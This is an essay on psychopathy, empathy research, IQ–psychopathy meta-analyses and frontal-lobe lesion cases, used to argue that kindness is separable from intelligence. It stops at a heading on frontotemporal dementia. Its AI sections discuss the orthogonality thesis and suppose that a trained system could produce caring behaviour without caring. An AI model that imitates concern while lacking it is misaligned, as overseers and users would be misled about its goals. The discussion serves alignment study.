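# Psychopathy and human variation in empathy as evidence that kindness is separable from intelligence

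## What it would mean for kindness to be separable from intelligence

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. People with marked psychopathic traits can often say quite accurately that an act will hurt someone, but knowing this gives them little reason to hold back. *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"*, in The New Republic, quotes a remark that the criminal psychologist Robert Hare published in a 1993 book. The speaker sometimes feels bad about hurting people, but says that mostly it is like "how did you feel the last time you squashed a bug?" Hare warned that he could not be sure everyone in the book was a psychopath, so the remark is poor evidence about the condition, but it illustrates how someone can know that an act causes pain, make no obvious mistake in reasoning, and still not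 care much.

Psychologists want to know what such a person lacks. Philosophers are interested because they have long disagreed about whether reasoning alone could make anyone care about anything. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a machine could become very capable without becoming kind, and some point to human beings as evidence that it could.

### Pinel, Cleckley and the person without conscience

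Around 1800, most doctors and judges thought madness was a loss of reason. The French physician Philippe Pinel, following Locke, had thought so too, until he met patients at the Bicêtre asylum in Paris who were violent but whose understanding seemed intact. He called their condition *manie sans délire*, mania without delirium. Jones (2017), in *Moral insanity and psychological disorder*, traces the idea from Pinel to the English physician James Cowles Prichard, who in 1835 gave the name "moral insanity" to a wider group. ("Moral" at the time covered feeling and character as well as ethics.) Prichard's patients need not be violent. They could reason about any subject put to them, often "with great shrewdness and volubility", but could not behave decently in everyday life.

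Later writers often name Pinel as the first to describe psychopathy, and *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* credits him with a picture of "utter remorselessness". His own case histories fit that picture badly. One patient, a mechanic, kept his reason even during fits of fury. When he felt one coming on at home, he warned his wife, whom he loved, to run, and he was tormented by remorse afterwards. Another patient, a young landowner, threw a woman down a well in a rage, but when calm he managed his estate competently and was known for acts of compassion. Both men lost control of themselves but were still able to care about others. Pinel's cases show that conduct can fail while reason holds, which is a weaker claim than that a person can reason well and feel no remorse.

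The idea of the person without conscience comes from Hervey Cleckley, a psychiatrist at a state hospital in Georgia, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* appeared in 1941. According to The New Republic, about an eighth of his patients fitted no existing diagnosis. They talked pleasantly and passed mental examinations, but their records described lives in ruins. Cleckley compared the condition to an aphasia of the emotions, in which the patient can produce the right sounds but misses what they mean. One of his patients, a boxer called Max, sculpted religious figures out of chewed bread and gave them to the hospital staff. He then persuaded the staff to let him buy paints, then to give him a private studio, and finally to parole him. He promptly got into a bar fight and beat his wife.

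Cleckley thought the psychopath was "usually more clever than the average person". *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* (Bate, Boduszek and colleagues, 2014) quotes this view and reports that later research has given little support to the idea of superior intelligence. Cleckley himself hedged when he listed good "intelligence" among his sixteen criteria, putting the word in quotation marks because his patients did so many foolish things. They took great risks to steal and forge for tiny gains, and they wrecked whatever was going well for them. Max could read the hospital staff well enough to get what he wanted from them, but he could not stay out of trouble for long afterwards.

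So the founding description of psychopathy is very different from the cold mastermind of fiction. Cleckley also described a businessman, a scientist, a physician and a psychiatrist who, in his view, had the same inner disturbance but kept their careers. He called these cases incomplete manifestations of the disorder. They are more useful for judging whether a capable mind can lack kindness, but he had fewer of them.

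### Kindness, empathy and the measurement of psychopathy

Kindness is a motive to help others for their own sake. Someone who lacks this motive may still behave kindly to gain gratitude, a good reputation or a sale, and can look just like a kind person for years.

Psychologists usually study empathy, which is close to kindness but not the same, and they divide it into two capacities. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what another person thinks or feels, whether or not one cares. Good interrogators and good nurses both have it. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings, such as distress at their pain. It seems closer to kindness, but it is still different. A bystander may find an injured man's screams unbearable and walk away to escape them, while a surgeon who feels very little during an operation may have devoted her career to helping her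 patients. A low score on a measure of affective empathy is therefore indirect evidence that kindness is missing, and a high score on cognitive empathy is hardly evidence about kindness at all.

The standard instrument for measuring psychopathy is Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads their records, and scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2 points each, for a maximum of 40. The common cut-off is 30, but this is a convention, since the scale is continuous. Researchers divide the items into two groups, or factors. The first covers emotional detachment and includes interpersonal and affective traits such as callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation of others, and superficial affect, which is the example *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* gives. The second covers antisocial conduct, including impulsiveness,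 irresponsibility, poor planning and delinquency.

Of the two factors, emotional detachment is roughly the absence of kindness, while antisocial conduct is largely a failure of self-control and foresight, which most people would count as part of practical intelligence. Fewer than half of the twenty items measure detachment, so nobody can reach the cut-off of 30 on coldness alone. A man who cares for no one, plans carefully and has never broken a law would score well below it, and a study that recruits people who score above it would exclude him. Studies that report only the total score have a related problem, because the total mixes detachment with a kind of incompetence.

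Antisocial personality disorder is a related psychiatric diagnosis based mainly on persistent rule-breaking and harmful conduct. Many people with psychopathy meet its criteria, but the diagnosis covers far more people and, as The New Republic points out, overlooks lack of empathy and shallow emotion. Its prevalence is therefore a poor estimate of how many people lack kindness. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* reports that Cleckley had already drawn a very clear line between criminals and people with psychopathy. Another related term, callous-unemotional traits, refers to low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion in children and adolescents. These traits are in some ways a cleaner measure of coldness than the adult checklist because they exclude most of the misbehaviour.

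*Reliability and Validity of the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality* notes that psychopathy still has no single agreed definition and that some researchers question the factor structure of Hare's model.

### Four meanings of "separable"

The claim that kindness is separable from intelligence can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other three.

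The claim may be that the two are *uncorrelated*, meaning that across a large number of people, knowing someone's score on an intelligence test does not help predict their score on a measure of empathy or callousness. Correlational studies test this directly, but they provide limited evidence about how minds work, because a correlation describes only the differences among the people in the sample. Among healthy adults, the strength of the heartbeat presumably has nothing to do with vocabulary, even though a person needs a heartbeat to have a vocabulary. In the same way, kindness and intelligence could be uncorrelated across a population even if one required some minimum of the other. Two abilities can also be correlated even though a person can lose one and keep the other. Scores in reading and arithmetic go together, but a stroke can destroy a person's arithmetic and leave their reading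 intact.

That last example is a *dissociation*, in which one capacity is impaired while another is spared. The most dramatic cases come from brain injuries and rare genetic conditions. Researchers also use laboratory tasks to look for milder ones, such as people who correctly name another person's distress but whose bodies barely react to it. A dissociation in one direction could also arise if caring and reasoning depend on the same machinery but caring is more fragile, so that moderate damage impairs it first. To rule this out, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which other people show the reverse pattern, with impaired reasoning and intact concern for others.

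A third claim is that kindness and intelligence have *different causes*, such as different genes, upbringing or evolutionary pressures. Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. They can also estimate how far the genetic influences on one trait overlap with those on another. Genomic studies make similar estimates from DNA. Studies of upbringing and treatment test whether anything parents or therapists do can raise concern for others without affecting intelligence. Even if the two traits have different causes, one might still be unable to exist without the other.

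The final claim is that a mind can be *highly capable in practice and wholly without kindness*. This is what people usually have in mind when they bring up psychopaths in an argument, and it is a much stronger claim than the others. Practical capability here means pursuing aims successfully over years, among other people and despite setbacks, so a good score on a one-hour test of abstract puzzles doesn't establish it. A high score for callousness doesn't establish a complete lack of kindness either, because on a continuous scale it means very little kindness and need not mean none. (The mother of one of Cleckley's patients thought that her daughter really did mean to stop, but not "enough to matter".) The relevant evidence comes from people with marked psychopathic traits who do well in life, from surveys used to find such people outside prisons, and now from experiments on language models,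 in which researchers can measure capability and apparent concern for others separately.

The four claims also differ in how much evidence they need. Claims about correlation or causes are about populations, so one unusual individual can't prove or refute them. A claim that something can exist needs only one case, but the case has to be good, and meeting that requirement is most of the difficulty.

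### The orthogonality thesis

In discussions of AI, the idea that intelligence and kindness are separable is usually called the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that, with some exceptions, any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In these terms, kindness means having other people's welfare among one's final goals.

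Whether kindness is separable from intelligence depends largely on what intelligence means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and deliberately leaves out any richer notion of being reasonable. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit held that such a man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might be extremely good at getting what it wants while lacking whatever it takes to grasp them.

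The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple mind may not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that can alter itself and badly wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. A more important limit, which Bostrom gives in a footnote, is that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It doesn't imply that giving a very intelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also doesn't address how likely each combination is.

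In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that high intelligence places very little constraint on the final goals an agent could have. He begins with examples of scientists. He describes Darwin and Einstein as humanitarian, with reservations about Einstein's private life, Newton as vindictive, and Wernher von Braun as amoral. He says a few others, such as Shirō Ishii and Ted Kaczynski, behaved in evil ways. Armstrong says only that such examples "hint" at independence, and he is right to be cautious. He picked them because they are memorable, and a list of famous names cannot show whether clever people are on average kinder or less kind than others. The examples do count against the idea that high intelligence guarantees good behaviour.

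His other argument from human cases is stronger. He argues that if people can build a human-level AI at all, they could probably build one with a goal similar to any that a human has had. This is almost certain if the AI is a digital copy of that person's brain, and he thinks it is reasonable for other designs. Human goals range from a saint's to a serial killer's, so the possible goals of AI must vary at least as widely. On this reasoning, one capable person with no kindness would be enough to show that a human-level AI with no kindness is possible.

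Some people think that intelligence and morality cannot be separated in this way. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that consistency commits every agent to respecting other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Someone with a view like this can reply to the example of the clever psychopath that human beings are muddled and weak-willed, so a clever person can still fail to follow an argument to its end, or follow it and fail to act. A far more intelligent mind might not fail in either way. Human cases cannot rebut this reply, because no human being is intelligent enough to test it. For AI that exceeds human ability, Armstrong relies on other arguments, including that designers with bad aims would work hard to stop their machine from turning good. Human cases could still refute the more modest and more common belief that kindness arrives along with ordinary human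 competence.

Human cases cover only a small part of the space of possible minds, and Bostrom describes all human minds as a tight cluster within it. Even a person with no concern for others has the wants of an evolved animal, such as comfort, status and staying alive, which give other people something to bargain with. An artificial system might not have these wants.

### Three questions

The first question is whether a capable mind can lack kindness. All four meanings of "separable" are relevant to it, and the most demanding is the most relevant.

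How often kindness is missing is a separate question, and perhaps a more important one in practice. If nearly everyone who grows up in a human family comes to care about others, something in human genes or upbringing reliably produces kindness, even if it isn't intelligence. But the process is less dependable than it looks from inside a friendly society if kindness fails to develop fairly often under conditions that seem to favour it.

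The hardest of the three questions is what either answer implies for training AI. Nate Soares and Steven Byrnes, who write about AI risk, have both argued about it from the human case. Armstrong thought the main lesson of the thesis for designers was not to expect good goals to come automatically with high ability. Developers today can reward a system for what it writes and does. They also use imitative learning, in which the system learns to produce what a human would produce in the same context. Both methods can directly train the behaviour that usually goes with concern for others in people, but not the concern itself. A callous person with good cognitive empathy can produce that behaviour too.

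## Correlational studies: do more intelligent people care more?

The easiest part of the problem to study is whether kindness and intelligence go together across a population, because psychologists have measured both IQ and psychopathic traits in tens of thousands of people. If more intelligent people cared more about others, psychopathy scores would fall as IQ rose, and they do, but only very slightly.

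### Pooling the studies

*Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest collection, combining 94 studies with 46,784 participants in total. It included studies that used a standardised intelligence test and either a measure of psychopathy or a psychiatric measure of antisocial behaviour. It excluded studies that relied only on criminal records to measure antisocial behaviour, and it did not count tests of emotional intelligence as intelligence tests.

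Each study yields a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other. A plain average of the correlations would give a study of 30 people the same weight as a study of 3,000. The meta-analysis therefore converts each correlation to Fisher's z, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of participants, and gives more weight to the more precise studies. It also assumes that the true correlation varies from one kind of sample to another, so its result estimates an average over many kinds of sample.

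The average correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −.10 to −.04. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), an earlier draft of the same analysis, gives the sample size for this figure as 27,094 people. The correlation is therefore very probably real, but it is tiny, with intelligence and psychopathy sharing about half of one per cent of their variance. The correlation was −.13 for antisocial personality disorder and −.11 for conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children and adolescents who persistently break rules and violate other people's rights. The differences between these correlations and the one for psychopathy were too small to distinguish from chance, although both diagnoses rest mainly on behaviour and so might be expected to track intelligence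 more closely.

The studies' results varied far more than chance would allow, and Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues could explain little of the variation. Sex did seem to matter, with a correlation of −.19 in samples of women and −.03, indistinguishable from zero, in samples of men. They suggest that this difference may be related to the large number of male prisoners in the research, but they call their explanations speculative.

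A second meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2021), found almost the same correlation, −.075, in 34,253 people. It had stricter criteria for studies comparing "psychopaths" with "non-psychopaths", and included most of them only if the first group had met the usual cut-off of 30 and the second had scored well below it. Many of the same studies went into both analyses, so their agreement is better evidence that the result holds across methods than that it would replicate in new data. Michels also noted that hardly any of the original researchers had set out to study intelligence and psychopathy together. They therefore had little reason to withhold a weak correlation, and neither meta-analysis found signs of publication bias in the results on psychopathy.

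The dark triad of the title is psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which is a cynical and manipulative attitude to other people. Machiavellianism should be closer than psychopathy to the cold, patient schemer of fiction, because its definition includes careful planning and leaves out impulsiveness. Machiavellianism and narcissism each had a correlation of .02 with intelligence, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. The evidence here is thinner, with 1,901 people for Machiavellianism, and Michels doubts that people who score high on the existing questionnaires plan carefully, though they may like to think they do.

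### Charm, coldness and conduct

At first sight, intelligence is related to antisocial conduct but not to emotional detachment, the two parts of the total psychopathy score. In the 2019 meta-analysis, intelligence correlated −.09 with antisocial conduct and .01 with emotional detachment. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues concluded that risky and antisocial behaviour seems to drive the overall association. This would mean that more intelligent people behave slightly better but don't care more about others.

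But detachment combines several different traits. Researchers often split Hare's checklist further, into four facets, two of which count as detachment. The interpersonal facet covers superficial charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation. The affective facet covers lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility, and is the checklist's closest measure of whether someone cares. In the pooled studies, the interpersonal facet had a correlation of .14 with intelligence and the affective facet −.16, so averaging the two gives something close to zero. Detachment in these studies also included boldness, a trait of social confidence and fearlessness that appears in some psychopathy questionnaires. Boldness had a correlation of .15 with intelligence, but bold people aren't necessarily unkind.

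The facet results rest on few correlations, from six for the antisocial facet to twelve for the affective one, so it helps to compare them with individual studies. Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*, used a long-running study of boys from a white working-class area of London. The boys took tests of vocabulary and abstract patterns at age 8, and 292 of them had an interview at 48 that included a short version of Hare's checklist. González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, tested 269 men aged 18 to 25 in Swedish prisons.

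| Facet of psychopathy | Pooled studies | London men, 40 years later | Swedish violent offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (charm, manipulation) | .14 | −.07 | .04 |
| Affective (coldness, lack of remorse) | −.16 | −.19 | −.16 |
| Lifestyle (impulsiveness, irresponsibility) | −.05 | −.19 | −.05 |
| Antisocial (early and varied offending) | −.12 | −.26 | .02 |

The link between charm and intelligence looks unreliable. It appeared in neither of the individual studies, nor in Michels. Coldness is the only facet with a similar figure in all three columns. Every man in the Swedish sample was a violent offender. Among them, intelligence was unrelated to the antisocial facet, yet the colder men still scored slightly lower on the IQ test. So the relation between coldness and intelligence can't simply be a by-product of people with lower scores committing more crime.

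People with psychopathic traits tend to miss school, and Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues point out that lost schooling could lower their test scores, in which case the traits would cause the low IQ. The London study makes this less plausible because the boys were tested at 8 and interviewed at 48, although a callous child may already have begun to do badly at school by 8. The social class of the boys' families did not account for the result. The correlation with the total psychopathy score was −.24, over three times the pooled figure, but it still leaves about 94% of the variance in psychopathy unexplained.

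Allen, Briskman and colleagues (2013), in *Heartless and cunning?*, studied 361 young people aged 9 to 18, mostly from disadvantaged families, and asked parents about their children's callous-unemotional traits. After adjustment for antisocial behaviour, hyperactivity, sex and disadvantage, these traits were unrelated to verbal or nonverbal IQ. This may mean that callousness has no connection with intelligence once misbehaviour is accounted for, contrary to the Swedish result. But children who are callous without being antisocial or hyperactive are unusual, so adjusting for bad behaviour may also remove some of the callousness. Parents may also judge remorse differently from a trained interviewer with access to a prison file.

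Cold people are probably slightly less intelligent on average than warm people. This is weak evidence against the claim that kindness and intelligence are strictly uncorrelated, and much stronger evidence against the popular idea that clever people tend to be heartless.

### What a correlation of −.07 means for one person

A small correlation like this one can still matter at the extremes of a distribution. Suppose intelligence and psychopathy are both normally distributed, and call someone highly psychopathic if they are in the top 1% for psychopathy, which is at least 2.33 standard deviations above average. Now consider people with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the average for intelligence.

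With a correlation of −.07, the expected psychopathy score of these people is −.07 × 2, or 0.14 standard deviations below the general average. Their scores vary almost as much as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of √(1 − .07²), or 0.998. To reach the threshold, they must therefore score 2.47 of their own standard deviations above their own average. About 0.67% of them will, compared with 1% of the general population and 1.42% of people with an IQ of 70.

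So a very intelligent person is about a third less likely than average to be highly psychopathic. That is quite a large relative drop for such a small correlation, but the likelihood is still far from zero. A city of a million people would have about 23,000 residents with an IQ above 130, and on these assumptions roughly 140 of them would be in the top 1% for psychopathy, compared with about 230 if intelligence made no difference.

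If we repeat the calculation with coldness alone, using the correlation of −.16, about 0.37% of people at an IQ of 130, or one in 270, are in the coldest 1%. This is a better estimate here because coldness is closer to a lack of kindness than the total score is, but it rests on fewer studies. All these figures are rough, because real psychopathy scores don't follow a bell curve. Most people in ordinary samples score near the bottom of the scale, and a few score much higher. Still, the figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor for highly intelligent, callous people to be too rare to find.

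### Compassion and cooperation

A low psychopathy score means only that someone lacks certain bad traits. To see whether intelligent people are also kinder, psychologists can look at ordinary personality traits. In the standard five-trait model, the trait closest to kindness is agreeableness, the tendency to be considerate and get along with others. The links between intelligence and the five traits are generally modest. Another model includes honesty-humility, which covers fairness, modesty and an unwillingness to exploit people. Michels describes this trait as unrelated to cognitive ability, and says its absence probably best captures what the dark triad has in common.

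Agreeableness can be divided into compassion, which is concern for other people's feelings and welfare, and politeness, which is more about respecting others and avoiding conflict. More intelligent people tend to score higher on compassion and lower on politeness. That would fit the slight negative correlation between intelligence and coldness, since compassion is closer to kindness than politeness is. These opposite tendencies could also help explain why agreeableness as a whole has so little relation to intelligence. However, most of these measures are questionnaires in which people describe themselves, and more intelligent people may be better at seeing which answers sound compassionate.

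Behavior in experiments is harder to fake, and economists often study it with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose independently whether to cooperate. They might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. A player who cooperates with a stranger she will never meet again therefore gives up points for someone else's benefit.

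Repeating the game can change which strategy earns more points. Suppose that after each round there is a 75% chance of another, and that your partner will cooperate until you defect and will then defect for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you can expect 3/(1 − 0.75), or 12 points. If you defect from the start, you get 5 points now and can expect only 3 more, for a total of 8. An entirely selfish player who can do this sum will cooperate. If the chance of another round is only 25%, cooperating is worth 4 points and defecting about 5.3, so the same player will defect. With these payoffs, the two strategies are equally good when the chance is 50%.

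Some experiments suggest that groups with higher test scores sustain more cooperation in repeated games, but foresight would produce the same result in players who cared nothing for each other. A better test of caring is whether intelligent players still cooperate when the game is about to end, or when they play only once and nobody will find out. Even then, some people cooperate out of habit or because they think it is the rule, so a single generous choice doesn't establish kindness.

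### Crime and intelligence

The best evidence that values improve with ability comes from research on crime. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues review a large literature in which people with lower test scores are more likely to become delinquent when young and to offend as adults. They also have longer criminal careers and are more often violent in prison. Higher intelligence, by contrast, seems to protect people against offending. Because crime usually harms someone, these findings may seem to contradict the view that intelligence has almost nothing to do with how people treat each other.

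Intelligence does have something to do with how people treat each other, but crime is a poor guide to whether it makes them care more, because people have many selfish reasons to obey the law. Prison is unpleasant, and a criminal record makes it hard to get a job. Someone who foresees these consequences will commit fewer crimes even if he is indifferent to his victims, and someone with a good salary has less to gain from a burglary. Official records also count only the people who get caught, and an intelligent offender may be caught less often. The law also doesn't forbid every way of hurting people, so a callous man with a degree can lie to his colleagues and abandon his family without appearing in a crime survey.

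This reply is sound but incomplete, and two findings complicate it. The first is the correlation of about −.16 between intelligence and coldness, the affective facet of psychopathy. If intelligence improved only conduct, it should not have correlated with coldness at all. Some of the good behaviour of intelligent people may therefore come from slightly greater concern for others.

The other problem is that if foresight keeps intelligent people out of trouble, it should do the same for intelligent people who are callous, and the evidence that it does is poor. According to Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, Muñoz and colleagues found in 2008 that more intelligent psychopathic offenders were more violent, while Salekin and colleagues found in 2010 that intelligence made no difference to offending among people with high psychopathy scores. In the Swedish prisons, colder men had longer histories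 of aggression, and González Moraga and colleagues found that this was equally true at every level of intelligence. Prisoners are a biased sample, though, because any callous man whose foresight kept him out of prison would not be in the study. Among the adolescents studied by Allen and colleagues, callous-unemotional traits went with more severe antisocial behaviour regardless of intelligence. Intelligence seems to do less to keep callous people from harming others than the general statistics on crime would suggest.

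None of this explains the small correlation between coldness and intelligence. A difficult childhood might reduce both concern for others and performance on tests. Some of the same genes might also affect both, a possibility that twin and genomic studies can examine. Neither explanation would mean that intelligence makes a person kind.

### Prisoners, narrow samples and the limits of human intelligence

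Much of the research uses prisoners, for whom Hare designed his checklist. Callous people who are capable enough to do well in life matter most to the argument, but they are the least likely to be in these samples. If there are enough of them, the correlation between callousness and intelligence in the whole population could be less negative than the studies suggest, or even positive.

Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. A rater who interviews a prisoner judges his remorse partly from how he talks about his crimes. The rater may believe an articulate prisoner who only knows how remorse should sound, or miss real remorse in one who expresses it badly. Both errors would make intelligent people look warmer, compared with others, than they are. Questionnaires have the same weakness, since they depend on honest answers from people whose traits include habitual lying.

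A more technical difficulty is restricted range. If a study includes only people with fairly similar levels of psychopathy, the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence will be weaker than in the population as a whole. Michels found a possible sign of this in the original data from seven studies, with 966 people in total. The correlation was mostly about −.1 within the separate studies, but rose to −.32 when Michels pooled the data. With a correlation that strong, fewer than one in a thousand people with an IQ of 130 would be in the top 1% for psychopathy.

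Restricted range probably can't explain all of that jump, though. By the standard formula, for a true correlation of −.32 to shrink to −.1, psychopathy scores within each study would have to be less than a third as spread out as in the combined data. That would mean a standard deviation of about 2.4 points on Hare's 40-point scale. The Swedish prisoners, who were not among the seven samples, had one of 6.9. It seems more likely that the seven groups differed in their average scores for reasons specific to each group, such as the kind of institution it came from. Michels also had to convert some scores from different tests to a common scale, which could have added to the differences between groups. The meta-analytic figure of −.075 is based on far more studies, and Michels thinks it may be more credible.

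The hardest limit to get around is the narrow range of human intelligence. Among the London men, the highest combined IQ score was 128, so that study included no one of really exceptional ability. In the combined data from the seven studies, Michels found that a curve described the relation hardly any better than a straight line, so there was no sign of a level of intelligence at which psychopathy starts to fall sharply. But the average IQ in those data was 93, and Michels could not have seen a change that began at 150.

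Extrapolating the correlation gives little support to some people's argument that a mind far more intelligent than any human would be correspondingly kinder. If the correlation of −.07 held beyond the human range, the chance of being highly psychopathic would fall to one in a million only at about 34 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of over 600. An IQ of 600 has no meaning, because IQ scores rank people against other people.

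## Case reports: brain damage and genetic conditions that affect one and spare the other

Brain damage is better evidence than test scores of what happens to a mind that loses either kindness or intelligence. Test scores mostly show how the two vary across a population, whereas brain damage changes a person whose character and abilities other people already knew, and sometimes it changes one far more than the other.

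### What one patient can show

Someone who can still read after a stroke has destroyed their ability to do arithmetic evidently doesn't need the lost tissue for reading. One patient is enough for this conclusion if their brain was organised like other people's before the stroke and the reading test was sensitive enough to detect a loss as severe as the one in arithmetic.

A patient who stops caring but still reasons well may show only that caring is more fragile than reasoning. For example, both might draw on a single pool of brain tissue, with caring failing when less than 70% of it works and reasoning failing only below 40%. An injury that left 50% working would then produce a callous person who reasons well. But no injury to the pool could produce a caring person who can't reason, because any damage severe enough to stop reasoning would also stop caring. Finding both kinds of patient,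 a double dissociation, would therefore rule out the single pool. It would show only that each capacity needs something the other doesn't, and the two could still share everything else.

A case report can also mislead if its description is incomplete. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through the skull of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, who survived. A Harvard surgeon examined him and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". According to *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006), doctors then cited Gage for twenty years as evidence that damage to the front of the brain did little harm. In 1868 his own physician finally published the details that made him famous, reporting that Gage had become fitful, profane and obstinate and that his employers would not take him back.

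### Patient EVR

The best-documented modern case is EVR, a man whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He was a successful accountant, married with two children. At 35 he developed a large tumour that pressed on both frontal lobes. The surgery to remove it damaged both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

EVR went back to work after three months. He soon quit to go into business with a colleague the company had fired, and lost all his savings. Other employers hired him and then fired him for being late and disorganised. His wife left him, and he moved in with his parents, remarried and divorced again. He could spend a whole day shaving and washing his hair, and *Executive function in high-functioning autism* mentions that he might take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. He refused to throw away dead houseplants,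 five broken television sets or three bags of empty orange juice cans.

None of this showed in his test results. Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120, his performance IQ 108 and his memory score 140, where the average is about 100. He also did well on a card-sorting test that many patients with frontal damage fail, and his results on a personality questionnaire were normal. In one evaluation, his problems were judged to be emotional rather than neurological, and treatable with psychotherapy.

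EVR could also reason about right and wrong when someone asked him to. In one test question, a psychiatrist refuses to treat a patient after learning that the man once resorted to cannibalism to survive. EVR answered that a psychiatrist's duty was to treat the man's illness, whatever he had done. Loring and Meador think the most valuable thing about the case is this gap between EVR's sound judgement about other people's problems and his terrible judgement about his own.

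### Had EVR stopped caring?

Little in EVR's case suggests that he had become callous, although Eslinger and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy". His manners and temper remained appropriate, and he mainly ruined his own life. Greene and Haidt (2002) write that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than others. By 1999, the Iowa group that studied EVR had seen more than 25 people with prefrontal damage from adulthood, and reported that they generally didn't steal or attack anyone.

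Group studies do find some loss of concern. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that patients with damage to this region give less money to anonymous strangers than healthy people do, and are less likely to repay a stranger who has trusted them with money. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game in which they divided money. Healthy participants offered more to a partner they believed was suffering, but the patients did not.

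In a questionnaire study that Schneider and Koenigs review, however, patients with ventromedial damage like EVR's were less inclined to take other people's perspectives, but said they caught other people's feelings as easily as anyone. Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus had the opposite pattern, which makes this a double dissociation between cognitive and affective empathy. The ventromedial pattern is also the reverse of the one expected in developmental psychopathy, which begins in childhood without any known injury and is supposed to leave cognitive empathy intact and reduce affective empathy. But the evidence on the brain-damaged patients is inconsistent. An earlier questionnaire study found both kinds of empathy reduced, and physiological tests have found that these patients react less to pictures of people in pain.

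Scheffer and colleagues tested whether these patients avoid empathy when they have the choice. On each of 40 trials, participants chose to describe either the feelings of a refugee child in a photograph or the child's appearance. The 13 patients with ventromedial damage chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with damage elsewhere and 37% for healthy people. The researchers had predicted that the ventromedial patients would choose feelings least often. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference, and writing about a child's feelings is much easier than helping a child. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that this damage simply removes interest in other people.

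EVR's case is therefore good evidence that a person can keep high test scores after a ruinous change in behavior. It is weaker evidence that a person can keep them after losing kindness, because nobody clearly established that EVR had lost his.

### Damage in infancy

Two adults injured in infancy come much closer to the popular idea of a psychopath. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and Damasio, 1999) described a 20-year-old woman who was run over by a vehicle at 15 months and a 23-year-old man who lost part of his right frontal lobe to tumour surgery at three months. Both seemed to recover completely.

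When the woman was three, her parents noticed that punishment had almost no effect on her. By 14 she needed residential treatment. She stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and was violent. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man lied for no apparent reason, threatened and sometimes attacked people, and ignored the child he had fathered. Neither showed any guilt. Both came from stable middle-class homes with attentive, college-educated parents, and their siblings had turned out well.

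Both patients did normally on tests of general knowledge, memory, language and arithmetic, and the woman read better than 86% of people. But unlike EVR, they also failed at reasoning about moral problems. Faced with a dilemma, they mainly asked how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. EVR had decades of normal social life before his brain damage, so he could still recall what people ought to do, whereas these two may never have learned it. Later work with a larger group, which Schneider and Koenigs review, also found that people injured early approved of more blatantly selfish acts than people injured as adults. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* reports that one person injured early thought it would be fine to harm an annoying boss.

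These cases suggest that ordinary intelligence and a good home are not always enough to produce concern for others. Anderson and colleagues compared their patients with children who lose the language areas of the brain at a similar age, many of whom later speak surprisingly well because other areas take over. The two patients had shown much less recovery of this kind. Two patients are too few for a conclusive comparison, especially since their injuries were in somewhat different places. Anderson and Tranel (2009) later reported that early prefrontal damage generally causes serious social problems, though outcomes vary, and that children with brain damage elsewhere did not show the same pattern.

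Both patients lacked practical ability as well as kindness, though. They couldn't hold a job and depended on their parents for money. They did very badly on most trials of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning a series of moves to shift a stack of discs. Anderson and colleagues noted that the patients' aggression was impulsive and their attempts to cover up their misdeeds almost childlike, whereas psychopaths often use aggression to get something they want.

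### Frontotemporal dementia

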